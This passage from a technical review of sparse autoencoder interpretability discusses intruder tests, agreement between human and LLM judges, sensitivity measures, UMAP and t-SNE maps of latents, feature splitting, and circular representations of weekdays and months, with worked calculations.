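or about 15 percentage points for 10 questions and 11 points for 20. A latent that scored 65% could easily have a true rate of 50% or 80%. This noise does not explain away the correlation with Claude, because random errors tend to lower a correlation. But 56 latents are a small sample, and a 95% confidence interval for the 0.85 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.91.

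There is also little evidence about people other than the authors. Two human labellers' scores correlated at 0.87 on 40 latents, but each labeller answered only three to five questions per latent. If they had answered different questions, chance errors would normally have kept the correlation well below 0.87, so they probably saw the same ones. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one labeller's and 0.69 with the other's.

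The intruder also usually comes from unrelated text, so a judge can often find it by spotting a broad topic, without knowing exactly what activates the latent. The latent that fired on "coff" would score well, because a random fifth passage stands out from four containing "coffee" or "coffin". The test would show that the latent is consistent, but not whether it represents coffee or a string of letters.

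### The larger sample of 2026

The conference version, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026), nearly doubled the sample, to 105 latents. The main results barely changed. Human accuracy was 64% overall and again 78% in the highest deciles, and the rank correlation with Claude was 0.83.

The embedding method improved much more. Paulo and Belrose trained a larger embedding model on passages from about 300 clear latents of another model, and its scores then correlated with the human ones at 0.78, compared with 0.42 without this training. A language model taking the intruder test did about as well, with a correlation of 0.75 on the same measure.

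They also tested SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and a related kind of sparse network on Pythia-160M, but only with automated methods. Intruder scores from a language model correlated with fuzzing scores at 0.83 for Gemma and 0.70 for Pythia. The automated methods therefore broadly agree on these models too, but the comparison with people used only SmolLM2.

The human intruder scores correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores but at only 0.48 with detection scores. This is surprising, since van der Ben and colleagues found detection the most stable method and fuzzing unreliable. A likely reason is that fuzzing and the intruder test both mark particular tokens, while detection concerns the whole passage. Fuzzing must also have been more reliable in this experiment, because random errors limit a score's correlation with any other measure to about the square root of its reliability, and a reliability of 0.27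 would allow only about 0.52. Paulo and Belrose based each fuzzing score on 100 questions, which would reduce the noise.

### Intruders from another decile

A variant of the test can show whether a latent's meaning depends on how strongly it fires. All five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different decile of activation strength than the other four. If the latent stands for a single concept that is either present or absent, strong and weak activations should look alike, and the judge should do no better than the 20% expected by chance. If the concept comes in degrees, the judge should find the intruder more easily when the two deciles are further apart, whichever of them supplies it.

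Paulo and Belrose ran this version on 3,700 latents with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. Accuracy reached 51% when the four passages came from the highest decile and the intruder came from the lowest. They conclude that most of the latents cannot both have a single meaning and represent an on-off concept. But when the four passages came from a low decile, accuracy was never above chance, and it fell to about 13% when the intruder came from a high decile. A concept that simply varies in degree would not produce this asymmetry.

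A plausible explanation is that strong activations share a clear theme and weak ones do not. A passage about a tourist attraction looks out of place among four about the Golden Gate Bridge. But among four loosely related passages, the one about the Golden Gate Bridge may look the most typical, so the judge picks another. This would fit what Templeton and colleagues saw when they graded weak activations.

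### Checking the judge against people

Two studies from 2026 compared the description-based methods with people. Jin and colleagues had three annotators each repeat the whole process for 30 latents. The annotators read the activating passages, summarised them and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate each latent. On average, 97.3% of their predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini, the study's judge. But their scores for individual latents had a correlation of only 0.74 with the judge's, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators.

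Both figures can be true because the scores barely varied. A match of 97.3% leaves about 12 disagreements among 450 predictions, and each one changes a latent's score by 1/15, or 6.7 percentage points. If 12 disagreements fall at random on 30 latents, the human and model scores for a latent differ with a standard deviation d of about 4.2 points. When both sets of scores have the same standard deviation s, their correlation is

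r = 1 − d² / (2s²)

With the same 12 disagreements, r is 0.74 if s is 5.8 points and would be 0.98 if s were 20 points. The average score in the study was about 92% for four of its five SAE designs, so most latents were near the top of the scale and a single disagreement could change their order. Many of the predictions were also easy. In the example with round shapes, a judge that marked nothing would agree with a perfect judge on about two-thirds of the passages.

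GPT-5-mini therefore looks like a good substitute for people when researchers want an average score for an SAE, but a less reliable one when they want to rank its latents. The choice of model matters most in borderline cases. When Puri and colleagues had several models rate how clearly passages expressed a concept, GPT-4o mini agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as unrelated and 79% of those it rated as clear matches, but on only 45% of those it rated as partial matches. Passages that activate a latent weakly are often partial matches.

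He et al. gave three annotators an easier task. For each of 50 latents, the annotators read a description and chose which of two texts activated the latent. One text activated it strongly and the other not at all. With the descriptions from SAEExplainer, they chose correctly 43.67 times on average, compared with 25 expected from guessing. They would have scored about the same by knowing 37 answers and guessing the other 13. The result shows that people can use these descriptions to recognise strong activations, but the test included no weak ones.

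### Texts that should activate a latent

Like human ratings, the intruder test starts from texts on which a latent fires, so it reveals little about the latent's sensitivity. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure sensitivity without using a description of the latent. They give a language model 15 texts on which the latent fires and have it write ten similar ones. For a latent that fires on "watermelon", the new texts might mention a watermelon-eating contest. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new texts on which it fires.

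They applied the method to a public SAE with about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B. Most latents scored well, but sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with the automated interpretability score. Of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 (about 2%) fired on a fifth or fewer, so severe failures were uncommon in this group.

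A low score could also mean that the language model had written unsuitable texts. Tian and colleagues checked this by showing human annotators 62 texts that had failed to activate the latent, mixed without labels with real activating texts and texts written for other latents. The annotators called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's activating passages, compared with 83% of the real ones, and judged only one of the 62 unrelated. Most failures therefore seem to be due to the latents rather than the texts.

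Average sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider, both in SAEs with 65,000 to a million latents and across seven smaller SAE variants. One known cause is that a narrow latent can take over cases from a general one, as the latent for "Lily" did in the children's-story model. But Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely, or that often stopped firing when the passage was shortened. This removed 51% of the latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of a million. If the excluded latents were less sensitive than the rest, the real decline with width would be steeper.

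### Matching latents to human annotations

People have already labelled the concepts in some large image collections, so researchers can compare latents with those labels instead of recruiting raters. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* for SAEs on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used a collection of bird photographs labelled for details such as belly pattern, and another of everyday scenes labelled for objects.

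To compare a latent with a label, they computed the F1 score, which combines specificity and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × (images with both) / (images that activate the latent + images with the label)

The same formula works for text. For the invented Arabic latent with a specificity of 81% and a sensitivity of 62%, the F1 score is 2 × 810 / (1,000 + 1,300) = 0.70. Since an SAE may split a concept among several latents, Klotz and colleagues also matched each label to a group of up to three latents, and counted the group as active if any of its members fired. These groups consistently matched the labels better than single latents.

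A latent can match a label well by coincidence. If all the birds of one species have striped bellies, a latent for that species may match the label "striped belly" without responding to stripes. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one detail at a time, for example turning a solid belly into a striped one, and removed failed edits by hand. They measured how often the latents matched to the new detail switched on and how often those matched to the old detail switched off. If the latents for the new detail switched on in 40% of the pairs of original and edited images, and those for the old detail switched off in 30%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score would be 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

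They ran the same measurements on an untrained SAE and on random activations. Matching scores dropped clearly, and scores on the edited images fell almost to zero. Such controls matter because high automated scores do not by themselves show that an SAE has recovered features the model uses, as Heap et al. (2026) point out in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

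The effect of width depended on the measure. Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, matches with the labels improved up to 2,048 latents, even after subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. But the response to edits peaked at a small width and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, three of the four SAE designs also responded less well to edits at the largest widths, although their matches did not get worse. The response of the fourth design, Matryoshka SAEs, kept improving up to 2,048 latents but was lower overall than that of the other designs.

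These SAEs are far smaller than those for large language models, so the best width found here can't be used to predict the best width for those larger SAEs. The labels also cover only concepts that somebody chose to record, so a latent that accurately tracks any other concept gets no credit.

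## Maps of latents: what plots and clusters show

Ratings and intruder tests evaluate latents one at a time. Researchers compare the latents' decoder directions, usually by cosine similarity, to see how latents relate to one another. These directions have 512 dimensions in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied and thousands in larger models, so researchers use software to plot each latent as a dot on a flat map.

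### From decoder directions to a flat map

The two usual methods for mapping latents are UMAP and t-SNE. Both are designed more to keep near neighbours together than to preserve the distances between distant points.

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, describe a procedure with two stages. In the first, UMAP finds the k nearest neighbours of each point and links the point to each neighbour with a weight:

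weight = exp(−(d − ρ)/σ)

Here d is the distance to the neighbour and ρ is the distance to the closest neighbour. UMAP sets σ for each point so that that point's k weights add up to log₂ k.

Suppose distance is 1 minus cosine similarity and k is 4, so the weights must add up to 2. If a latent's four nearest neighbours have cosine similarities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, their weights are 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. A latent in an emptier region, whose nearest neighbours have similarities of only 0.20, 0.16, 0.12 and 0.08, gets the same four weights. The closest neighbour always has a weight of 1, however far away it is.

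The link between two latents may have a different weight in each direction, a and b, and UMAP combines these into a single weight, a + b − ab. It then places each latent as a dot on the plane, pulls linked dots together according to the weight of their link, and pushes randomly chosen dots apart until the layout settles.

t-SNE turns the distances between points into similarities, does the same for the dots on the map, and moves the dots until the two sets of similarities match as well as possible. Its main setting, the perplexity, is roughly a guess at how many close neighbours each point has.

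### What the maps distort

UMAP rescales distances around each point, so a loose group of latents and a tight one can look equally compact. t-SNE has the same effect. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) mapped two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the clusters looked about the same size. The gaps between clusters are also unreliable. When one pair of clusters was five times as far apart as another, t-SNE at low perplexities made all the clusters look equally distant.

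t-SNE and UMAP can also produce clusters from noise. When Wattenberg and colleagues used t-SNE to map 500 random points from 100 dimensions, the map showed dramatic clumps at a perplexity of 2. McInnes and colleagues compare the problem in UMAP to seeing constellations among the stars. It is worst with small samples and low values of k, the number of neighbors UMAP considers for each point. With both methods, the layout also changes from run to run, and the axes have no meaning.

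*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that we cannot always tell from a t-SNE map how strongly the original data is clustered. In one example, the map shows two clear clusters although the original distances are almost all equal. Decoder directions may be close to this case. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have a cosine similarity of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.04, so nearly all pairs are nearly perpendicular and therefore almost equally far apart. The paper also proves that t-SNE cannot show one point as far away from all the others, so a latent unlike any other would not stand out. These proofs do not establish how often such distortions occur. Earlier theoretical work showed that t-SNE preserves round, well-separated clusters when they exist.

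Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers and found that researchers often use t-SNE and UMAP for unsuitable tasks. The methods are good for finding neighbours and clusters, but poor for comparing distances or densities. On a map of latents, two adjacent dots probably have similar decoder directions, but the size of a cluster and its distance from other clusters mean little. Researchers can check a cluster by computing the cosine similarities between its members' decoder directions.

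### Neighbourhoods of related latents

Bricken and colleagues used UMAP to put the decoder directions of three SAEs, with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents, on one map. The map showed tight clusters for Arabic script, base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits) and many other specific contexts.

Templeton and colleagues explored neighbourhoods of latents in the much larger SAEs they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They measured closeness by cosine similarity in the full space, so the distortions of a map do not affect which latents count as neighbours. Latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco, were near the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park were further away, and some for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still.

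The latents near one for immunology included a group for weakened immune systems, others for particular diseases such as flu, and others for antibodies and vaccines. A separate group in the same neighbourhood concerned legal and social immunity. Medical and legal immunity share a word and a loose idea of protection, so latents can be close because of shared vocabulary as well as shared subject. The latents near one for inner conflict did not form clear clusters, but those about weighing trade-offs were far from those about guilt and reluctance.

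Templeton and colleagues chose these three neighbourhoods and did not measure how often a typical latent's neighbours are related to it. A rater could measure this by taking random pairs of neighbours, mixed with random pairs of distant latents, and judging whether each pair is related.

A model may also have a concept that is missing from the map. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their widest SAE. To look for a concept, they gave the model a phrase that named it, took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had a person judge whether any of the latents' descriptions specifically covered the concept. An SAE became more likely than not to have a latent for a concept once the concept's frequency in the training text reached roughly one divided by the number of live latents. With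 12 million live latents, that is about once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, an SAE would need about a billion live latents to reach the same odds for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

### How latents split in wider SAEs

Wider SAEs add latents for rare concepts and also split general latents, like the one for punctuation, into narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues named this feature splitting. Their SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their SAE with 1 million latents, two in the one with 4 million, and eleven in the one with 34 million.

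The three base64 latents differ in ways nobody had thought to look for. One responds more to letters and another to digits. The digit latent makes the model less likely to predict another digit next, probably because the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. The third latent seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It fires on base64 that encodes ordinary text. A rater who saw only this latent's passages might well have called it a poor duplicate of the other two.

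Bricken and colleagues studied splitting by linking latents from different SAEs if they fired similarly on the same tokens. They followed three latents for technical writing from the narrowest SAE to wider ones. Some latents split and others merged, so the links did not form a tree with separate descendants for each latent. Latents for more specific contexts also had more specific effects. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose promoted words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while one for "the" in texts about machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier".

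Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an SAE of unlimited width would find an ideal set of very specific features, and that the model stores features with similar effects close together. If they are right, a narrow SAE summarizes this set, with each latent covering a group of true features, so choosing the correct width matters less than it might seem.

A rival view is that the broad features are the real ones and splitting is a side effect of the sparsity penalty, which rewards combined latents such as "red triangle". *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that supports this view by breaking latents into more basic parts.

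A map cannot decide between these views, because both predict clusters. Suppose the true features are "mathematics", "the" and "a", with perpendicular directions m, t and a, each of length 1. An SAE that combines them might learn the directions (m + t)/√2 and (m + a)/√2. Their cosine similarity is

(m + t)·(m + a)/2 = 1/2

which is more than eleven standard deviations above the average for random directions in 512 dimensions. The two latents would be close neighbours on the map even though the model had no separate feature for "the" in mathematics.

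### Parallelograms

Li and colleagues measured how latents are arranged at three scales, mainly in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. At the smallest scale, they looked for groups of four latents that form a parallelogram or a trapezoid. Four points form a parallelogram if, for example, the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen". They form a trapezoid if the two steps are parallel but differ in length, as would happen if the steps from Austria to Vienna and from Switzerland to Bern had the same direction but different lengths.

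To search for such shapes, Li and colleagues computed the differences between pairs of decoder directions and grouped similar differences together. Each group should have corresponded to one relation, such as country to capital, but they found mostly noise.

They looked for the reason in the model's activations at an early layer, where many latents respond to a single token and have decoder directions close to that token's activation vector. Using lists of word pairs with known relations, they found that even the groups of four words expected to form parallelograms or trapezoids were usually far from those shapes. The largest source of variation in the differences between paired words' vectors was word length, which has nothing to do with the relation.

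A toy example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that moving from a country to its capital adds 1 along a "capital" axis, and that each extra letter adds 0.3 along a perpendicular "length" axis. Vienna has one letter fewer than Austria, and Bern has seven fewer than Switzerland. The two steps are therefore (1, −0.3) and (1, −2.1), and their cosine similarity is

(1 + 0.63) / (√1.09 × √5.41) = 0.67

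Without the length axis, the steps would be identical.

Li and colleagues removed such distractors with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions along which labelled groups differ most compared with the variation inside each group. The groups became much tighter, and the parallelograms and trapezoids much more accurate. But this result is for model activations, not decoder directions, so the search among latents still failed. The method also requires labels showing which pairs share a relation. With many dimensions and few pairs, it can make even arbitrary groups look separate, so the best check would be to test it on word pairs not used to fit it.

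### Lobes of latents that fire together

At the middle scale, Li and colleagues tested whether latents that fire in the same documents also have similar decoder directions. They used an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 41 latents firing on each token. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, took up to four blocks of 256 tokens from each, and recorded which latents had an activation above 1 in each block.

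They then needed a score for how strongly two latents are associated. The one that worked best was the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Let n₁₁ be the number of blocks in which both latents fire, n₁₀ the number in which only the first does, n₀₁ the number in which only the second does, and n₀₀ the number in which neither does. Then

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √((n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀))

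Suppose that, in 1,000 blocks, both latents fire 30 times, only the first 10 times, only the second 20 times, and neither 940 times. Then

φ = (30 × 940 − 10 × 20) / √(40 × 960 × 50 × 950) = 28,000 / 42,708 ≈ 0.66

If the two latents were unrelated, they would both fire in only about 40 × 50/1,000 = 2 blocks. The table compares the five scores Li and colleagues tried, for the related pair and for an unrelated pair whose latents fire just as often.

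| Score | Calculation | Related pair (30 shared blocks) | Unrelated pair (2 shared blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | (both + neither) / all blocks | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Jaccard | both / at least one | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Dice | 2 × both / (total for first + total for second) | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Overlap | both / total for the rarer latent | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Phi | formula above | 0.66 | 0 |

Simple matching barely distinguishes between pairs of latents, because most latents are inactive most of the time. The Jaccard, Dice and overlap scores work well here but rise for latents that fire often. Two unrelated latents that each fire in half of all blocks have a Jaccard score of 0.33 but a phi of 0.

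Li and colleagues used these scores, but not the decoder directions, to sort the latents into groups, which they call lobes by analogy with the brain. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split mainly into one for chat and parliamentary debate and one for scientific papers. On a t-SNE map of the decoder directions, each lobe was in its own region.

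Since such a map can mislead, they also ran two tests that do not use one:

- They sorted the latents again, this time by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the average for randomly shuffled labels.
- They trained a simple classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction and tested it on the 20% of latents that it had not seen. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the average for random directions.

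Chance therefore cannot explain the lobes. Part of the pattern seems to come from the model's processing, not only from which words occur together in documents. Latents with similar decoder directions tended to fire together at layers 0 and 12, but the tendency was weaker at layer 0, where the model has processed the text least.

### The shape of the whole cloud

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues found that the cloud of decoder directions is spread more widely along some axes than others. They computed the eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix, which give its variance along each of its main axes. The eigenvalues fell off approximately as a power law, in which the variance along axis number i is proportional to i raised to a negative exponent. In a round cloud, they would be roughly equal.

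The exponent was −0.47 at layer 12, −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. At layer 12, the variance along the 100th axis would be about 11% of the variance along the first (100^−0.47 ≈ 0.11), compared with about 33% at layer 0. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer dimensions. The decline was much steeper for decoder directions than for the model's activations, so the shape of the activations does not fully explain it. Splitting could contribute to the decline, since many similar latents for one topic would stretch the cloud in that topic's direction, but the study did not test this.

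Li and colleagues also measure clustering, but this result is harder to interpret. They define clustering entropy as the amount by which the cloud's entropy is lower than that of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, so a higher value should mean more clustering. They report lower values in the middle layers, yet conclude that clustering is strongest there.

### Significance and quality

The lobe tests rejected the null hypothesis that related latents are scattered at random. This shows that decoder directions contain some information about which latents fire together, but the number of standard deviations does not measure how much. With 16,000 latents, random shuffling hardly changes the agreement score, so even modest agreement is many standard deviations from chance.

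A result 954 standard deviations above chance can be compatible with a loose relationship between two groupings of latents. Li and colleagues used adjusted mutual information, a score that averages 0 for random groupings and is 1 for identical ones. If each grouping had two equal halves, the standard deviation under shuffling would be about 0.00006, so this result would be a score of about 0.06. About 64% of the latents would be in matching halves, compared with 50% by chance. With ten equal groups, the score would be about 0.16. The true strength of the agreement depends on the number and sizes of the groups.

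These tests also do not rank SAEs. A good SAE and a mediocre one could both differ greatly from random directions. Comparing their scores would not show which is better, because nobody knows how much clustering the correct set of latents would have. Suppose an SAE split every latent into two with almost the same direction, which fired at different points in the same documents. Its directions would probably match its co-firing patterns better than before, although it had found no new concept.

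A specific prediction about shape would be more informative, because an SAE could fail to match it. The search for parallelograms tested one such prediction, and another is that the days of the week form a circle.

### Two dictionaries compared by their maps

Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, used maps to compare two sets of latents. The study concerns InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose early layers contain well-documented families of neurons, such as detectors for curves at different angles. The maps can therefore be checked against these known families.

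A group crosscoder is a variant of an SAE. It receives the network's activations for one image and must reconstruct the activations for 32 versions of it: 16 rotations, each with and without a mirror reflection. Each latent's decoder direction therefore has 32 blocks, one for each version. To compare two latents, Gorton rearranged the blocks of one to simulate every rotation and reflection and kept the highest cosine similarity. By this measure, a detector for curves that open to the left is a near neighbour of one for curves that open to the right.

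The UMAP plot of the group crosscoder's latents showed distinct clusters that largely matched the known families. One cluster contained divot and corner latents, which ranged from angular to curved. The plot for a standard SAE on the same layer showed meaningful structure within families, such as curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were less obvious.

However, the maps used different measures of distance. The group crosscoder's measure ignores rotation, so it groups family members that differ only in angle. The standard SAE's map used ordinary cosine similarity, which keeps them apart. The clearer clusters may therefore come as much from the measure as from the latents. Gorton describes an earlier approach that records how each latent of a standard SAE responds to the rotated and reflected images, then compares those responses in a way that ignores rotation. This could have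 made the comparison fairer, but the paper doesn't include results from it. Gorton also judges the separation by eye, without a score for how well the clusters match the known families.

Without using a map, Gorton also compared the blocks of a latent's decoder direction with one another to find the rotations at which the pattern repeats. For curve detectors it repeated only after a full turn, while for a line detector it also repeated after half a turn, as expected from the geometry of curves and lines.

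### Families of latents in scientific abstracts

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared SAEs of different sizes numerically. They trained TopK SAEs on text embeddings of the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine learning papers. Each embedding is a single vector that represents a whole abstract.

To study splitting, they matched each latent in a larger SAE to the latent in a smaller one with the most similar decoder direction. Some latents recurred almost unchanged, with similar descriptions and activations. Others covered part of what a broader latent in the smaller SAE covered, as Bricken and colleagues had found. A few had little in common even with their closest match, so the smaller SAE had apparently missed their concepts. Every latent has a nearest neighbour, so a match alone is not evidence of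 splitting.

O'Neill and colleagues also looked for families within a single SAE, each with a broad parent latent and several narrower children. They began with latents that had high automated interpretability scores and counted how often each pair fired on the same abstract. They kept only the strongest links between latents, avoiding loops, and pointed each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one. Each connected group of latents formed a family. They then removed the parents and repeated the process to find smaller families inside the larger ones.

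In the astrophysics SAE with 3,072 latents, children typically fired with their parent about 11 times as often as with one another. In the machine-learning SAE of the same size, the ratio was 2.4. To test whether a family has a common theme, GPT-4o wrote one description for the whole family and predicted which abstracts would activate the family.

| Abstracts | Active latents / width | F1 score of family descriptions | Co-firing inside families relative to outside | Share of latents in clear families |
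|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 16 / 3,072 | 0.86 | 5.1 | 36% |
| Astrophysics | 32 / 6,144 | 0.86 | 4.7 | 31% |
| Astrophysics | 64 / 9,216 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 24% |
| Machine learning | 16 / 3,072 | 0.73 | 8.4 | 23% |
| Machine learning | 32 / 6,144 | 0.73 | 7.3 | 30% |
| Machine learning | 64 / 9,216 | 0.80 | 1.8 | 41% |

For astrophysics, the smallest SAE is best or joint best in every column. For machine learning, the largest SAE has the best descriptions and the most latents in clear families, but by far the weakest contrast in co-firing. Which SAE looks best depends on the subject and the measure. Width and the number of active latents increase together, so the table cannot separate their effects.

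The contrast in co-firing partly results from the method, since O'Neill and colleagues formed the families from latents that fire together. The same procedure would find some families in random data, so a comparison with shuffled activations would show how much of the contrast is real. The description scores are better evidence, because grouping latents by co-firing doesn't guarantee that a family will have a theme GPT-4o can recognise.

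O'Neill and colleagues also tested families of latents in a search engine for papers. They strengthened or weakened a family in a query's embedding, and a language model had to identify the changed topic from the new search results. Changing a family worked about as well as changing a single latent, but it beat having a language model rewrite the query only when weakening a topic. They suggest that weakening a topic works better when all its related latents are suppressed, whereas strengthening a general topic does not require every narrow child latent to fire.

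## Circles and other curved concepts

A single direction represents the days of the week poorly because it puts Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, even though Monday follows Sunday. A circle keeps every day next to its neighbours, but it needs two dimensions, and a latent has only one decoder direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore used groups of latents to look for such shapes in language models.

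They count a feature as multidimensional only if it does not split into simpler ones. Latitude and longitude vary independently, so they are two one-dimensional features. A set of dog breeds splits into one feature per breed if only one breed is present at a time. A circle does not split, because each coordinate limits the other. On a circle of radius 1, a point with a horizontal position of 0.6 must have a vertical position of 0.8 or −0.8.

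### Days and months in order

Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar decoder directions. For each group, they ran text through the SAE and rebuilt the activations from that group's latents alone, skipping tokens on which none of them fired. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and plotted the rebuilt activations on pairs of these directions.

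In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, one group of latents produced a circle of weekdays, another a circle of months, and a third a circle of the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component reflected how strongly the concept was present. The circle's radius changed with that strength, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

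The online post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the interesting result is the order of the days, not their closeness. Seven days placed at random around a circle have a one in 360 chance of being in calendar order, in either direction. For twelve months, the chance is about one in 20 million, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Engels and colleagues also scored 1,000 groups in GPT-2 by how hard they were to split into simpler features. The circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The researchers could not explain why they found so few other interpretable shapes. Few may exist, the clustering may have missed them, or they may have more than two dimensions.

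### Moving a day around the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles by giving the models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, about as many as it would by guessing, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

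For Mistral and Llama, they trained a probe to find a plane in which the activations for the seven days formed a circle. They moved the point for the day in the problem to another day's position on the circle, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the problems. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as swapping in the other day's whole activation. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

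These planes came from labelled examples, so the researchers repeated the test with the plane found using SAE latents in layer 8 of Mistral. They subtracted the new answer's score from the original answer's, so a negative number means the model scored the new answer higher. The average was −2.01 with the SAE's plane and −2.58 with the probe's. When they applied both planes to layer 6, the SAE's plane still worked (−2.32) but the probe's did not (0.03).

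The circle found using a group of latents therefore affects the model's answers, although fitting it inside the SAE's plane still required labelled days. The experiment held the rest of the activation at its average, so it shows that the circle is enough to set the answer, but not that the model normally relies on the circle alone.

### Building a circle from straight directions

Suppose a concept's values lie on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has four latents with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). It needs the two negative directions because activations cannot be negative. The point at 30 degrees is (0.87, 0.5), so the first latent fires at 0.87 and the second at 0.5. The SAE can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly with at most two latents.

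Now suppose that only the latent nearest to the point may fire. If the angle between them is φ, the best activation value is cos φ and the squared error is sin²φ. With n evenly spaced directions, the average over the circle is

mean squared error = 1/2 − (n/4π) sin(2π/n)

| Number of directions | Mean squared error with one active latent | Average sum of activations with two active latents and no error |
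|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 1.01 |

The right-hand column gives the quantity that the L1 penalty applies to when two neighbouring latents reconstruct each point exactly, which can't fall below 1. By either measure, extra latents reduce the training loss, even though four were enough to describe the circle perfectly.

### Latents spent on one shape

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. As they increased the number of latents from 4 to 8 to 24, each latent covered a shorter arc. They call this tiling. The loss kept falling slightly until the circle had dozens of latents. They use "manifold" for a curved, low-dimensional shape such as the circle.

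Tiling can leave fewer latents for rare features. Suppose a circle is present on one token in ten and has 24 latents, one of which fires at a time. A 25th latent would reduce the squared error on those tokens by about 0.00044, or 0.000044 averaged over all tokens. The first latent for a separate feature of strength 1 removes a squared error of 1 whenever that feature occurs. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, adding the 25th circle latent therefore reduces the average error more if the other feature occurs less than about once in 22,000 tokens.

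Michaud and colleagues turn this trade-off into a model of SAE training. If feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, the total loss is

loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where Lᵢ is the loss on feature i when it occurs. They assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each shape falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the SAE's width. If β is smaller, it grows only as the width to the power (1+β)/(1+α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features.

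For the one-latent circle, the error falls roughly as 1/n², so β is 2 and adding latents to the circle soon brings little benefit. Shapes with more dimensions are harder to cover, and Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for spheres in six to eight dimensions. They also simulated an SAE with 100 million latents, which found only 3 million features when the most common feature was a shape with β far below α and every other feature was simply on or off.

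Michaud and colleagues do not settle whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows the true α or β. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, the latents' firing frequencies fall with exponents between −0.57 and −0.74. They interpret this as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula has an exponent of −(1+α), so these exponents would make α negative, which is outside the range the model covers.

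The strongest evidence against heavy tiling comes from their tests with points that varied in strength as well as position, as the days do in GPT-2. In these tests, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension, as in the exact four-latent solution. This is probably because the encoder's offset is fixed. A latent that fires within 15 degrees of its direction at strength 1 would fire within 61 degrees at strength 2 and never at strength 0.5. A TopK SAE compares latents with one another instead, so it might still tile such a shape, but the experiments covered only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs.

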